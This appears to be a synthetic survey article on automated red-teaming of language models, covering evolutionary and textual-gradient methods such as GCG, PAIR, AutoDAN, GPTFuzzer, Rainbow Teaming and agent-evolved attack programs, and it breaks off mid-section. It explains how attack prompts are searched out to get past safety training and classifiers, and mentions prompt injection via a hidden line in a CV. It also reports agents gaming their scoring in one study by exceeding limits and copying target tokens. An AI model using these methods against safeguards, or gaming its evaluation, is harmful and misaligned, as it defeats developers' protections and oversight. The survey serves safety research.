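# Evolutionary and textual-gradient optimisation of attack prompts for red-teaming language models

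## Attack prompts, red-teaming and the search loop

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots and AI agents both run on such models, and agents can also operate tools such as a calendar or an email account. A prompt is the text that a user or an application sends to the model. An attack prompt is designed to make the model act against the wishes of its developer or its user.

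Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. People first did this to language models by hand, but since 2022 researchers have increasingly used programs that try a prompt, score the reply, revise the prompt and try again. The program can revise prompts by evolution, varying a population of prompts and selecting among them. It can also use textual gradients, in which a language model writes a criticism of a failed prompt to guide the next version.

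### Safety training and two ways around it

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that the very large collections of internet text used to train language models contain a good deal of objectionable material. A model trained only on this text can produce such material, so developers train it further to decline harmful requests, often by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. They usually also add a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation, and separate filters that block bad outputs. Each company partly decides for itself what counts as harmful. Meta's policies, for instance, address election interference, a natural concern for a company that runs social networks.

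Safety training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests, but it does not reliably remove the underlying ability to fulfil them. Zou and colleagues describe such measures as after-the-fact repair of models that can already generate harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the terms. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who is attacked. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer, while in a prompt injection a bad actor works against the user, for example by getting an agent to leak private data or delete files. The attacker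 doesn't need access to the system. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, an applicant might hide a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. If the model obeys, the applicant has carried out an indirect prompt injection.

That example comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL injection is an old attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix this vulnerability and should limit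 the damage a successful attack can do.

The distinction also matters for automating attacks. A program can often check whether an injection worked by looking at whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. Checking a jailbreak is harder because it usually means deciding whether a piece of prose contains the forbidden content.

### Why testers turned from lists to search

In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, and hostile users soon had it sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft took it down and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with the episode because it shows why developers need red-teaming to find overlooked attacks before release.

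The easiest test to run uses a fixed list of known attack prompts, but such a list quickly becomes outdated. Its prompts worked against earlier models when they were published. Developers then train new models on those prompts or similar ones, and write filters that catch them, so scores on the list improve whether or not the models have become harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that such overfitting does more harm in security than elsewhere in machine learning, because real attackers deliberately look for what the list leaves out. Rewording a known prompt is often enough to get past a model's defences, and David C warns against filters that block known phrases because an attacker has endless ways to say the same thing. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview of red-teaming practice, cites the discovery that GPT-4 was vulnerable to requests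 in languages that were rare in its safety training. An old list is still useful for checking that known vulnerabilities remain fixed, but it can't be used to estimate how the model would fare against a persistent attacker.

Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that human experts still routinely beat automated methods, but experts are expensive. Purpura and colleagues report that crowds of cheaper workers tend to write many versions of one idea. A search program costs less per attempt and produces new attacks against whatever system it is testing. As with any other kind of testing, failing to find attacks does not prove that none exist, and Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

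### The four-step loop

Nearly all the automated methods share a four-step structure, described by Nasr and colleagues: propose, score, select, update. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has instructed a chatbot never to write the word "pineapple", and a tester wants to know whether some prompt will make the chatbot, called the target model, write it.

1. **Propose.** A second language model, the attacker model, receives the objective and writes one or more candidates, each a prompt that might work.
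2. **Score.** The program sends each candidate to the target model and passes the reply to a judge. The judge can be a simple rule (does the reply contain the word?), a trained classifier or another language model. It returns a number, the candidate's fitness. On a ten-point scale a flat refusal might earn 1, a description of a spiky tropical fruit 5, and the word itself 10.
3. **Select.** The program keeps the candidates with the best scores and drops the others.
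4. **Update.** The program adds the candidates, replies and scores to a feedback log, which the attacker model receives before it writes the next round.

The loop stops when a candidate reaches the qualification threshold, a score the tester set in advance, or when the budget of attempts runs out. The judge's mistakes matter because a long enough search can end on a reply that gets a passing score but does not do what the tester meant.

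A graded scale gives the search more information than a yes-or-no verdict. If the judge can only return 0 or 1, the selection step can't distinguish between failed candidates, and only the text of the replies can guide the search. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, define the task in this binary form, as finding a prompt *P* such that Judge(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* is a reply drawn at random from the target model's distribution of replies to *P*. Because the model samples its replies, the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single attempt is a noisy measurement. Chao and colleagues reduced the noise by setting the target's sampling temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely token each time, but users of a live product may not have access to this setting.

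Methods differ mainly in how they carry out the steps of the loop. In reinforcement learning, the update changes the attacker model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nasr and colleagues had their attacker model revise a candidate over five rounds, ran 32 of these sessions for each test case, and then adjusted the weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. Human attackers follow the loop too. In a competition the same team organised, contestants typed an attack, watched the agent respond, kept what worked and edited it.

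### Levels of access

Which methods a tester can use depends on what the target gives away. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can observe its internal states and compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to models with public weights. All the methods work with white-box access, including gradient-based search.

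With black-box access that includes probabilities, the attacker sends prompts and receives the model's scores for possible next tokens, but no gradients. In the pineapple case, the chatbot might refuse a hundred candidates in identical words, yet the forbidden word would have been slightly more probable under some of them. A search can rank candidates by that probability and build on the highest-ranked ones. A filter's confidence score can be used in the same way, and Nasr and colleagues fed such scores back to their attacker when they tested filters.

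With text-only black-box access, the attacker sees only the finished reply, so the fitness score must come from a judge. Evolutionary search still works because it needs only a number for each candidate. Methods in which a language model rewrites prompts after reading the replies also work, as does reinforcement learning, since the gradients it uses belong to the attacker model. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evolutionary attacks and defences, adds that gradient-free search also suits prompts because they consist of discrete words, and usable gradients over discrete objects are difficult or impossible to obtain.

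Other authors define these levels differently. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls everything between that and near-ignorance "gray-box". It also classes adaptive attacks, which respond to the particular defence in use, as white-box. This can mislead, because an attacker who receives only text can still adapt to a defence by watching what it blocks. Nasr and colleagues ran their reinforcement-learning attack in much this way.

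### From fuzzing to attacker models

Finding faults by automated trial is much older than language models. In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, set a class project in which a program fed random input to standard UNIX utilities, and between a quarter and a third of them crashed. Miller called the technique fuzzing. Later fuzzers stopped relying on pure chance. American Fuzzy Lop, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, mutates existing inputs and keeps the mutants that reach new parts of the code, which is essentially a genetic algorithm. Success is easier to recognise in fuzzing than in attacks on language models, because a crash can be identified without a judge.

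Perez and colleagues, then at DeepMind, brought the approach to language models in February 2022. One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions, written with no examples to imitate, produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The team then gave the writing model some of these questions as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive answers, which is a simple form of selection with a feedback log. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but the model kept reusing one trick, and 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible". Loss of variety under strong selection is a persistent problem in search, and evolutionary methods have their own ways of addressing it.

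In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which needs white-box access. GCG adds a short string of tokens after the user's request and optimises only that string. It minimises *L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*), where *x* is the request, *s* the added string and *y* an opening in which the model agrees to answer. The method relies on the assumption that a model that begins by agreeing will carry on. At each step GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for every position in the string, draws a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, computes the true loss for each and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A typical run optimised about 20 tokens over 500 steps, testing 512 swaps per step, or about 256,000 in total.

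Surprisingly, strings optimised on small open models transferred to commercial chatbots whose internals the team could not access. They worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest this may be because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The strings generally looked like gibberish, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is can catch them.

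Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao and colleagues introduced in October 2023, produces attack prompts in ordinary prose without using gradients. An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the prompt and reply together. The whole conversation so far then goes back to the attacker model, which must also assess how its new attempt improves on earlier ones. The target sees each prompt without the previous attempts. In the main experiments, PAIR needed at most 90 queries per request, a tiny fraction of GCG's budget. These were split into 30 parallel conversations of three rounds each, because the team found that running more conversations worked better than running longer ones. PAIR did well against several models of the day but almost entirely failed against Llama 2 and two versions of Claude. Three rounds give the attacker model little chance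 to use the feedback, so some of PAIR's success probably came from the number of separate starts.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR two months later with a method called TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning. At each round, the attacker model writes several variations where PAIR writes one. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, then scores the replies to the rest, and only the highest-scoring prompts go forward. TAP never combines two prompts into a new one. The team tested the method with each addition removed in turn. Against GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since superseded, the full method succeeded on 84% of the test requests, compared with 48% when it wrote a single variation per round. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the number of queries nearly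 doubled.

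## How a population of attack prompts is evolved

An evolutionary algorithm goes further than TAP because it keeps a population of candidates and can combine two of them into a third. Computer scientists developed these algorithms for problems where they could measure how good a solution was but had no formula for improving it. A tester with black-box access is in the same position.

### One search, step by step

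The best-known evolutionary algorithm is the genetic algorithm. The program starts with a population of candidates, often variations on a few handwritten prompts. It measures the fitness of each and picks parents, giving fitter candidates a better chance. Mutation creates a new candidate by changing a single parent. Crossover combines material from two parents, for instance the opening sentences of one and the closing sentences of the other. The program then fills a fixed number of places in the next generation by selecting from the new and old candidates based on fitness. Many designs copy the best few across unchanged, a rule called elitism, so that the search never loses its best candidate. The cycle repeats until a candidate reaches the qualification threshold or the program reaches its generation limit.

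Suppose a toy chatbot guards the codeword "velmora". A judge scores each reply from 1 (reveals nothing) to 10 (contains the whole word), and the tester sets the threshold at 9. The program holds four candidates at a time, keeps the best two and uses their offspring to replace the other two.

| Generation | Candidates and scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 2, B 3, C 5, D 1 | Keep C and B |
| 2 | C 5, B 3, E 6 (mutation of C), F 7 (crossover of B and C) | Keep F and E |
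| 3 | F 7, E 6, G 4 (mutation of F), H 9 (crossover of E and F) | H reaches the threshold, so the search stops |

The search took eight queries, and the average score rose from 2.75 to 5.25 to 6.5. G scored worse than its parent, which is common, and selection would have removed it in the next round. B never scored above 3, yet it supplied half of F. A program that kept only the best candidate would have discarded B. Every candidate in the third generation descends from C, so whatever was distinctive about A and D has been lost.

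When scores are noisy, elitism can keep a mediocre candidate for many generations because of one lucky score, unless the program tests it again.

### Random edits and rewriting

Traditional fuzzers mutate their inputs by random edits, such as flipping bits or inserting stray bytes. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain that this works badly on prompts because random edits break the grammar or sense of a sentence, and the resulting nonsense is unlikely to get past a model's safety training. GCG succeeds with gibberish, but only because it uses the gradient to choose its token swaps.

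Most evolutionary systems therefore use a language model as the mutator. It can rephrase a candidate, shorten it or change its subject and still return readable text. Because it samples its output, the same instruction applied to the same parent gives a different child each time. However, every mutation requires a model call, and the mutator tends to favour certain kinds of changes, which can leave whole regions of the search space unexplored.

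In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of mutation. Their genetic algorithm attacked Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, with 520 harmful requests. It succeeded on 42% of the requests when it mutated prompts by swapping in synonyms, and on 56% when a language model rewrote them.

### AutoDAN: a genetic algorithm on two levels

AutoDAN's starting population consists of a language model's rewrites of one well-known jailbreak that users had written by hand. For fitness, Liu and colleagues took over GCG's measure, the log-probability that the target begins its reply with a set phrase of agreement. The top few prompts pass straight to the next generation. The program draws parents from the rest, choosing prompt *i* with probability

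*P*(*i*) = exp(*S*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*S*ⱼ),

where *S*ᵢ is its fitness. Because *S*ᵢ is the logarithm of a probability, exp(*S*ᵢ) is the probability itself. A prompt that makes the agreeing phrase twice as likely is therefore twice as likely to become a parent.

Liu and colleagues found that the loss stayed flat from one generation to the next in a plain version of the algorithm, so they added a second level. The word-level step scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then averages this with the word's previous score to reduce noise. High-scoring words replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. The sentence-level step swaps sentences between two parent prompts at several points, and the language model rewrites some of the results. The search stops when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals.

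The team added the parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. A basic genetic algorithm that started from a plain instruction succeeded on 27% of the requests to Llama 2. Starting from the hand-written jailbreak raised this to 42%, adding rewriting by a language model raised it to 56%, and adding the second level raised it to 61%. GCG's success rate was 45%. The hand-written jailbreak worked on only 2% of requests when used unchanged, so the search had turned an almost useless prompt into a fairly effective one. But the choice of starting point added about as much as rewriting by a language model, and roughly three times as much as the second level.

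AutoDAN needs no gradients, but according to Dong and colleagues it uses the target's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it did poorly when Llama 2 had a strong system prompt, and compare this to the vanishing-gradient problem in training neural networks. If every candidate scores about equally badly, selecting the highest-scoring ones does little to improve the population.

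### GPTFuzzer: choosing which prompt to mutate

GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues modelled on American Fuzzy Lop, needs only the target's text responses. It evolves templates, which are prompts with a blank where any question can go, so a successful template may work for many requests. The starting pool held 77 templates that people had posted online. In each iteration, the program picks one template, has ChatGPT mutate it, inserts a question and queries the target. If the attack succeeds, the program adds the new template to the pool. Otherwise, it discards it. ChatGPT can mutate a template by writing a new one in the same style, merging it with another, adding material at the start, shortening it or rephrasing it.

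The program must decide which template to mutate next. Always picking the most successful one neglects the others, while picking at random wastes queries. One standard compromise, the upper confidence bound, gives each template the score

*r̄* + *c*√(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r̄* is its average reward so far, *n* the number of times the program has picked it, *N* the total number of iterations and *c* a constant. The second term is large for templates the program has rarely tried. Say that after 100 iterations one template has an average reward of 0.6 from 50 picks and another has 0.3 from two picks. With *c* at 0.5 they score 0.81 and 1.18, so the neglected template goes next. With *c* at 0.1 they score 0.64 and 0.48, and the favourite wins again.

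Yu and colleagues worried that even this rule could keep selecting one early successful template and its descendants. Their method arranges the templates in a family tree and walks down from the root, choosing the best-scoring branch at each fork. It adds a fixed chance of stopping early, so that older templates are still sometimes selected, and reduces the reward for successes far down a line of descent.

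The team labelled 7,700 replies by hand and trained a small classifier on most of them to judge replies automatically. On questions that were not in its training data, the classifier matched the human labels 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 71% for a search for refusal phrases. AutoDAN uses this kind of search to decide when to stop.

For some targets the search was hardly necessary. The best hand-written template worked on 99 of 100 questions against both ChatGPT and Vicuna. Llama 2 7B was harder, as the best template worked on only 20 questions and all 77 templates failed on 46. Yu and colleagues gave GPTFuzzer up to 500 queries for each of those 46. They report success rates above 90% against both Llama 2 and ChatGPT, even when the starting pool contained only templates that had failed.

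### Rainbow Teaming: an archive with a place for each kind

AutoDAN looks for one good prompt per request, but a developer who wants to repair a model needs many prompts that work for different reasons. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a quality-diversity problem, where the aim is to find solutions that are each good and differ from one another. It adapts MAP-Elites, an earlier algorithm that stores solutions in a grid and compares each new one only with the solution already in its cell.

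The archive is a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with one prompt in each of its 100 cells. In every iteration, the program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. The mutator rewrites the prompt once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to its parent. Otherwise, the target replies to the new prompt, and the judge compares that reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. The program keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful reply.

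The central idea is to move prompts between cells. A prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another, so a successful prompt in one cell can be a starting point for neighbouring cells. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by running one version that ignored stored prompts and another that mutated them only within their own cells, and both did worse than the full method. Reusing stored prompts also helped in a harmless application, a search for trivia questions that the target would answer wrongly. Building on earlier questions filled 97% of the archive's cells, compared with 90% when each question was written from scratch.

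After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B drew replies that GPT-4 classed as unsafe. The search was free to choose what to ask for within each category. When the team gave it 100 specific harmful behaviours and a limit of 1,000 prompts, 66 prompts succeeded according to one classifier, covering 41 behaviours, but only eight succeeded according to another, covering seven. Eliciting any unsafe reply is evidently much easier than eliciting a specific harmful behaviour, and the count depends heavily on the judge. In a separate test on requests for help with cyberattacks, the automatic judge passed every prompt in the archives, while human experts passed 80% to 94%.

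Samvelyan and colleagues then built 15 archives against Llama 2 7B, 1,500 prompts in all, and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them. On the 300 held-out prompts from the other three, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point. But when the team ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the resulting archive succeeded, which is still less than half the original rate. The new search could adapt to the retrained model, whereas the held-out prompts came from the same search as the training prompts and so resembled them. The 39% is therefore a much better guide to how the model would fare against an attacker who keeps trying.

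### What RainbowPlus changed

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the grid but removes the limit of one prompt per cell. Its mutator generates a batch of candidates for the chosen cell, and the judge gives each one a fitness equal to the probability that the target's reply is unsafe. Every candidate that scores above 0.6 is added to the cell without replacing an existing prompt. Runs of 1,000 iterations against four open models produced between 6,000 and 10,500 prompts on average, compared with the 100 that Rainbow Teaming stores.

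Samvelyan and colleagues had avoided numerical scores for two reasons. They argued that language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two replies than when they grade one, and that a fixed scale can't separate prompts that have all reached the top. The second objection applies less to RainbowPlus, which only checks whether a candidate is good enough to store. The trade-off is weaker selection, because the program draws parents uniformly from all stored prompts. A barely adequate prompt is as likely to be chosen as an excellent one, and cells that fill quickly supply most of the parents.

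The larger collection was not noticeably more varied by Dang and colleagues' own measure, which is based on how many words the prompts share. When they took the best prompt from each cell, the set scored about the same as Rainbow Teaming's for three of the four models and slightly lower for the fourth. On HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81% of requests across 12 models, ten of which were open models with around 7 billion parameters. It did much worse on the two commercial models, succeeding on 29% of requests for GPT-4o Mini and 6% for GPT-4.1 Nano.

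### Why populations collapse

Selection itself reduces variety. If one prompt in a population of 100 leaves two descendants per generation, and each of those does the same, the line would number 128 after seven generations, more than the population can hold. AutoDAN's selection formula, applied directly to the toy chatbot's first four scores, would give C an 83% chance of becoming a parent, B 11%, A 4% and D under 2%. A line with a small lead can crowd out the rest within a few rounds, including lines that would have done better later.

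An archive slows this process but does not prevent it, because one prompt with minor changes may qualify for many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues showed this by turning off the filter that rejects children too similar to their parents. The archive's success rate rose from 92% to 99%, while the average overlap in wording between its prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The archive built without the filter looks better by success rate alone, but a developer who trained on it would mostly teach the model to refuse one attack.

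### Keeping several species alive

Speciation groups similar prompts as the search proceeds and has them compete mainly within their group, so nobody has to name the categories in advance, as they would for a grid. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, added speciation to ToxSearch, their earlier evolutionary system for provoking toxic replies, and named the result ToxSearch-S.

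Each species has a leader, its fittest member. After scoring a new prompt, the program measures its distance from the leaders, weighting the meaning of the prompts at 70% and the kinds of toxicity in the replies at 30%. A prompt close enough to a leader joins that species. The program puts the others in a reserve pool, from which new species can form. A species can have up to 25 members. If a species makes no progress for seven generations, the program freezes it, keeping its prompts but no longer breeding from them, so that queries go to species that are still improving.

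Shelar and Desell ran the search with and without speciation, five times each for 50 generations, against Llama 3.1 8B, using Google's Perspective API to score toxicity from 0 to 1. The best score was about 0.73 with speciation and 0.47 without. The median of the ten best prompts was 0.66 with speciation and 0.45 without. Speciation gave no gain lower in the distribution, where the 95th percentile was 0.30 with it and 0.31 without. This pattern would be expected if the version without speciation converged early on similar, mediocre prompts while the other kept exploring alternatives. The runs with speciation also covered more topics.

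Shelar and Desell also report that leaders of different species were on average 1.93 times as far apart as members of the same species. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program had already sorted the prompts largely by that kind of distance. They describe the results as preliminary because they ran each version only five times, with one target and one judge.

Shelar and Desell's follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), is larger and has less encouraging results. It compares four forms of speciation with an ordinary evolutionary search, giving each ten runs of 2,000 prompts. The four forms pair two measures of distance with two methods of grouping. One measure compares the general meaning of two prompts, and the other uses a model that predicts whether each prompt logically implies the other. The first grouping method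 puts prompts with a nearby leader, as before. The second links prompts that are close together and treats each connected cluster as a species.

Linking can chain together prompts that have little in common, because if prompt X is close to Y, and Y is close to Z, then X and Z land in the same species. On a test archive of 3,139 prompts, linking by general meaning put 1.7% of the grouped prompts in a species on the wrong topic. Linking by implication misplaced 81%, nearly all of them in one giant species.

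The searches produced the following results. Fitness is the average score of a run's 50 best prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Search | Median fitness | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning, linked | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication, linked | 0.80 | 2 |
| General meaning, leaders | 0.69 | 89 |
| Implication, leaders | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| No speciation | 0.60 | none |

Linking appears to yield higher fitness than using leaders, but the runs varied so much that the 95% intervals for the difference include zero under both measures of distance (−0.11 to 0.22 for general meaning, and −0.004 to 0.32 for implication). The 50 best prompts became less varied during the search in all four forms, despite speciation. The number of species did not predict success either, since a search with essentially one species tied for first place.

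Speciation did change the make-up of the population. Linking prompts by general meaning produced 21 top-scoring species, which covered 20 different topics. Linking them by implication left 70 top-scoring prompts outside any species. These covered only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to a single starting prompt. Two searches with the same fitness can therefore differ greatly in their use to a developer, who would learn of many more weaknesses from the search that linked prompts by general meaning.

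### Evolving the attack program

All these systems evolve prompts using a procedure that people designed. Since 2025, several teams have used language-model agents to evolve the procedure itself. In this work, each candidate is a program that carries out an attack, and its fitness is how well the attack works over a set of test cases.

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) starts with an archive of two attack systems and their success rates. In each generation, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the archive and writes several new systems. The program tries them on a small sample of requests, tests the best one in full and adds it to the archive. The new systems can also use a record of earlier prompts that failed or succeeded. Within six generations, one evolved system succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 60% for the strongest published method in the comparison.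 The evolved systems were also run unchanged against commercial models, all since superseded, and succeeded on every request to GPT-5.1 but on fewer than half of those to Claude Haiku 4.5.

The judge was fairly lenient, and when five people reviewed 200 of the replies, it had counted as successful a quarter of those the reviewers considered failures. A second judge, which grades how useful a harmful reply is, gave the attacks on Llama 2 an average of 0.58 out of 1. This was still well above the 0.12 it gave AutoDAN-Turbo, a later system that accumulates attack strategies.

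The evolved systems relied heavily on what people had already worked out. When Yuan and colleagues removed the better of the two starting systems, the search stopped improving after the second generation. When they replaced GPT-5 with the weaker DeepSeek-R1, the search never reached the same level. The attack programs themselves also collapsed into similar designs. In ten generations of programs aimed at Llama 2, all ten used attack templates and a genetic algorithm with mutation and crossover. Yuan and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 kept reproducing designs from the research literature.

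Two related systems, EvoSynth (2025) and RedDarwin (2026), also evolve programs with black-box access. EvoSynth evolves a separate program for each harmful request and attacks over several turns of conversation, whereas AgenticRed searches for one system that handles any request in a single turn. RedDarwin converts 47 published jailbreak methods into programs with a common interface, then has an agent improve and recombine them.

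*Claudini* (2026) applies the idea to white-box attacks. Its agents don't write attack text. They improve the optimiser, an algorithm like GCG that searches for a string of tokens to add to the prompt. An agent receives the code and results of 33 existing methods, then repeatedly proposes a variant, implements it, runs it on a fixed computing budget and studies the result. In most of the experiments, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

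The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the team then tested them on 40 others. In two independent runs, the best new methods got 75% and 80% of the requests past the classifier, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Several existing methods had fitted the training request almost perfectly but worked poorly on the others.

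In a second experiment, the task was to make small open models produce ten randomly chosen tokens, so tricks that depend on meaning could not help. For comparison, the team used Optuna, a standard tuning tool, to adjust the settings of 25 of the existing methods, with 100 trials each. The lowest loss from this tuning was 1.41, while the agent's best method reached 0.12. That method then succeeded in all 50 prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model Meta had trained to resist such attacks, compared with 82% for the best tuned method. The agent had never worked on that model or that task.

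Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to free a stuck search, such as changing some tokens at random after a long period without improvement. When the agent started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss was 2.12, worse than the tuned existing methods. GPT-5.5 also depended on existing methods, with a loss of 1.06 when it had the full library and 6.03 when it didn't. The paper suggests that the loop's design may partly explain this, because an agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea.

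The agents also exploited the scoring. After about 95 attempts on the safeguard model, Claude began lengthening the added string beyond the permitted limit and searching for random seeds that happened to score well, which improved its training score but not its results on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 was copying the target tokens into the starting input, and the team excluded that result.

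Although its methods need white-box access to the target, Claudini argues that anyone proposing a defence should at least show that it survives this kind of attack.

### Success rates from different papers

Four of these methods have published results against the same target, Llama 2 7B, but their success rates measure different things.

| Method | Success rate | What the percentage counts | Test of success |
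|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 61% | 520 fixed requests | No refusal phrase in the reply |
| Rainbow Teaming | 92% | 100 prompts in the final archive | GPT-4's verdict |
| RainbowPlus | 79% | 400 fixed requests, with several rewrites of each | A safety classifier from Meta |
| AgenticRed | 96% | Fixed requests from HarmBench | HarmBench's own classifier |

Each result is good evidence that the search found attacks under its own protocol. That can be enough for a developer, since one working attack proves that a weakness exists. But the table can't show which method is best, because even a single method's figure changes from paper to paper. Dang and colleagues list AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 2 7B as 0.5%, which they took from earlier work with different requests and a different judge. Their own runs of Rainbow Teaming also gave figures far below the original ones, at 36% to 47% on Llama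 3.1 8B and 3% to 14% on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used different targets from Samvelyan and colleagues, half as many iterations, and a mutator with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because the targets and the judge are the same, but authors usually tune their own method and run the others on default settings. In the Claudini experiments, tuning alone cut the loss of the strongest existing method from 4.02 to 2.45 on new targets.

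## How written criticism serves as a gradient

In most evolutionary searches, the mutator rewrites a candidate without first working out why it failed, and selection removes the rewrites that don't help. In textual-gradient methods, a language model reads the prompt, the reply and the judge's verdict, writes down what is wrong with the prompt, and then rewrites it to fix the fault. PAIR's attacker model already did this informally when it assessed its own attempts. The textual-gradient papers made it a procedure, modelled on how neural networks learn.

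### The analogy and its notation

An ordinary gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter (adjustable number) in a model. Each number measures how fast the model's error would grow if its parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, moving each one in the direction that reduces the error.

In the textual version, the prompt is the parameter and the judge's verdict is the loss, or error. A written criticism of the prompt is the gradient, and a rewrite that follows the criticism is the update step. The target model's weights do not change, so text-only black-box access is enough.

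Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, express this in the notation of calculus. Suppose a prompt *p* draws a reply *r* from the target, and the judge returns an evaluation *E*. One round then has three steps:

∂*E*/∂*r* = ∇(*r*, *E*)

∂*E*/∂*p* = ∇(*p*, *r*, ∂*E*/∂*r*)

*p*′ = step(*p*, ∂*E*/∂*p*)

Both ∇ and "step" are calls to a language model that return text. In the example of the chatbot that must never write "pineapple", a candidate prompt asks what the fruit looks like, the chatbot describes something spiky and tropical, and the judge gives the reply 5 out of 10. The first call criticises the reply for describing the fruit without naming it. The second call traces that fault to the prompt, which the chatbot could satisfy with a description alone. The third call writes a new prompt, *p*′, that a description would not satisfy.

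The second step takes the place of the chain rule. In calculus, the effect of the prompt *p* on *E* is the effect of *p* on the reply *r* multiplied by the effect of *r* on *E*. Instead of multiplying, TextGrad passes the criticism of the reply to another model call, which has to infer what in the prompt caused the problem.

Some parts of gradient descent, such as the step size, have no textual counterpart. Numerical training updates the parameters θ by the rule θ′ = θ − α ∂*L*/∂θ, where *L* is the loss and the step size α controls how far the parameters move. Without an α, a model rewriting a prompt may change one word or replace the whole prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the step size "undefined" in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*.

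A small enough step against a true gradient is also guaranteed to lower the loss, unless the gradient is zero. Written criticism is only a model's opinion of what went wrong, and it can be mistaken. *TextualVerifier* (2025) points out that TextGrad has no built-in check on its own reasoning, and adds one based on a vote across several model calls. The check raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% and used an average of 5.9 extra calls. Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves describe the gradient as a metaphor, and Melcer and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the metaphor does not accurately explain how these methods behave.

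### ProTeGi: criticism inside a beam search

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft, introduced the idea of using written criticism as a gradient. Its method, ProTeGi, improves prompts for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is sarcastic. One of the four test tasks was recognising jailbreak attempts, so textual gradients had a defensive use from the start.

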